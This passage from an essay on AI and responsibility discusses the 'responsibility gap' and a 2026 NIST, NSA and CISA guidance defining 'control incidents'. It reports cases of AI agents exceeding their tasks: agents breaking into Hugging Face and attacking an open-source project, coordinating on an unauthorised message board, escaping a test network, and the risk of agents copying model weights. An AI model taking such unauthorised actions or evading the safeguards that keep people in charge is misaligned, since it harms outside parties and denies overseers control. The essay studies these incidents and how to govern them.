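Criminal law is harder to adapt. Morris argued that he never meant his worm to damage computers. The appeal court upheld his conviction anyway, because the law required only that he intended to gain unauthorised access. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended even that in the attack on Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would presumably need a different offence.

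### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have known what would happen and had enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions, and so does an operator who follows the maker's instructions. But a machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

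The attack on the open-source project shows how this might happen. AISI set the hacking challenge but didn't ask for the attack, and Anthropic trained the model but didn't choose the target. The agent chose the target, but it can't pay compensation, and punishing it would achieve nothing. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so it wasn't learning in quite the sense Matthias meant, but its operators were just as unable to predict what it would do.

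Sven Nyholm, another philosopher, objected in 2018 that self-driving cars and military robots don't act alone, because people start them, supervise them and can stop or redesign them. He compared them to subordinates in a joint project, whose conduct the people in charge must answer for. The comparison works well for a car whose maker follows its performance and can update it, but less well for 1,200 agents whose message board OpenAI had not authorised, though OpenAI had chosen to run them and could switch them off.

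*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain a decision to the person it affected, no official who can explain it to the public, or nobody who sees it as their job to prevent the harm. The distinction is useful because each problem needs a different remedy. Harari's bank customer needs an explanation of why the loan application failed, which compensation would not provide. The open-source maintainer mainly needed somebody to prevent the attack.

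Matthias also seems to require too much foresight for responsibility. Knowing that dogs bite is enough to make a guard dog's owner responsible for the fence, though the owner can't know whom the dog will bite. A developer in 2004 might have been surprised when a learning machine did something harmful, but since the incidents of 2026, developers have had good reason to expect agents to exceed their tasks, even if they can't predict when or how.

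### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST develops technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA works to protect the country's infrastructure from cyberattacks. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term, so it doesn't imply that the systems are more intelligent than people.

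In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, and these actions breach the limits of the task or the safeguards that keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, so the operator need not have forbidden the exact action. The incident does not have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that carried a clear risk of a control incident but did not become one.

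NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. An agent could also cause a control incident by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

The definition would sort some cases like this:

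| Event | Who directed the action? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers use Claude to spy on organisations (2025) | The hackers | No |
| An agent obeys a command that a criminal hid in a web page | The criminal | No |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (2026) | Nobody | Yes |
| An agent finds a way out of its test network, and staff close it in time | Nobody | Probably a near-miss |
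| The booking assistant books the wrong Thursday | Nobody | No, since it stayed within its task |

Investigators can apply this definition without knowing why an agent acted. It covers both an agent that attacks somebody to finish its task and an agent with a goal of its own. An opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, sensibly recommends that incident reports separate what an agent did from theories about what it intended. It adds that an agent's own explanation is no substitute for logs.

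The guidance also narrows the responsibility gap. It tells organisations to design their security assuming that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. A developer who has read it cannot easily claim that the next break-in was unforeseeable, although the guidance is voluntary and no court has to follow it.

Most of the ten practices extend existing cybersecurity advice, which supports the view that old rules need to be revised rather than replaced. The revisions may be substantial, however. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's warning that procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants also feared that agents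 could fail faster than people can respond.

Print and broadcasting had plenty of scandals, but the equipment never caused this sort of incident. In 1631 the king's printers in London produced a Bible with the commandment "Thou shalt commit adultery", but the press only copied a person's mistake. In 1987 an intruder briefly took over the signals of two Chicago television stations. That was more like a cybersecurity incident, because the stations were the target.

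The closest counterpart to a control incident with an AI agent is an employee acting against her employer's wishes. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russian state television, walked onto the set of the live evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Her employer had not told her to do it, and she got past every control meant to keep such messages off the air.

Broadcasters have therefore always faced this problem with their staff, though not with their transmitters. Some of the ten practices would also suit a television station, such as giving everyone only the access their work requires. Others would make no sense for human staff. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to close off any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights, a risk that broadcasters have never faced with human editors.
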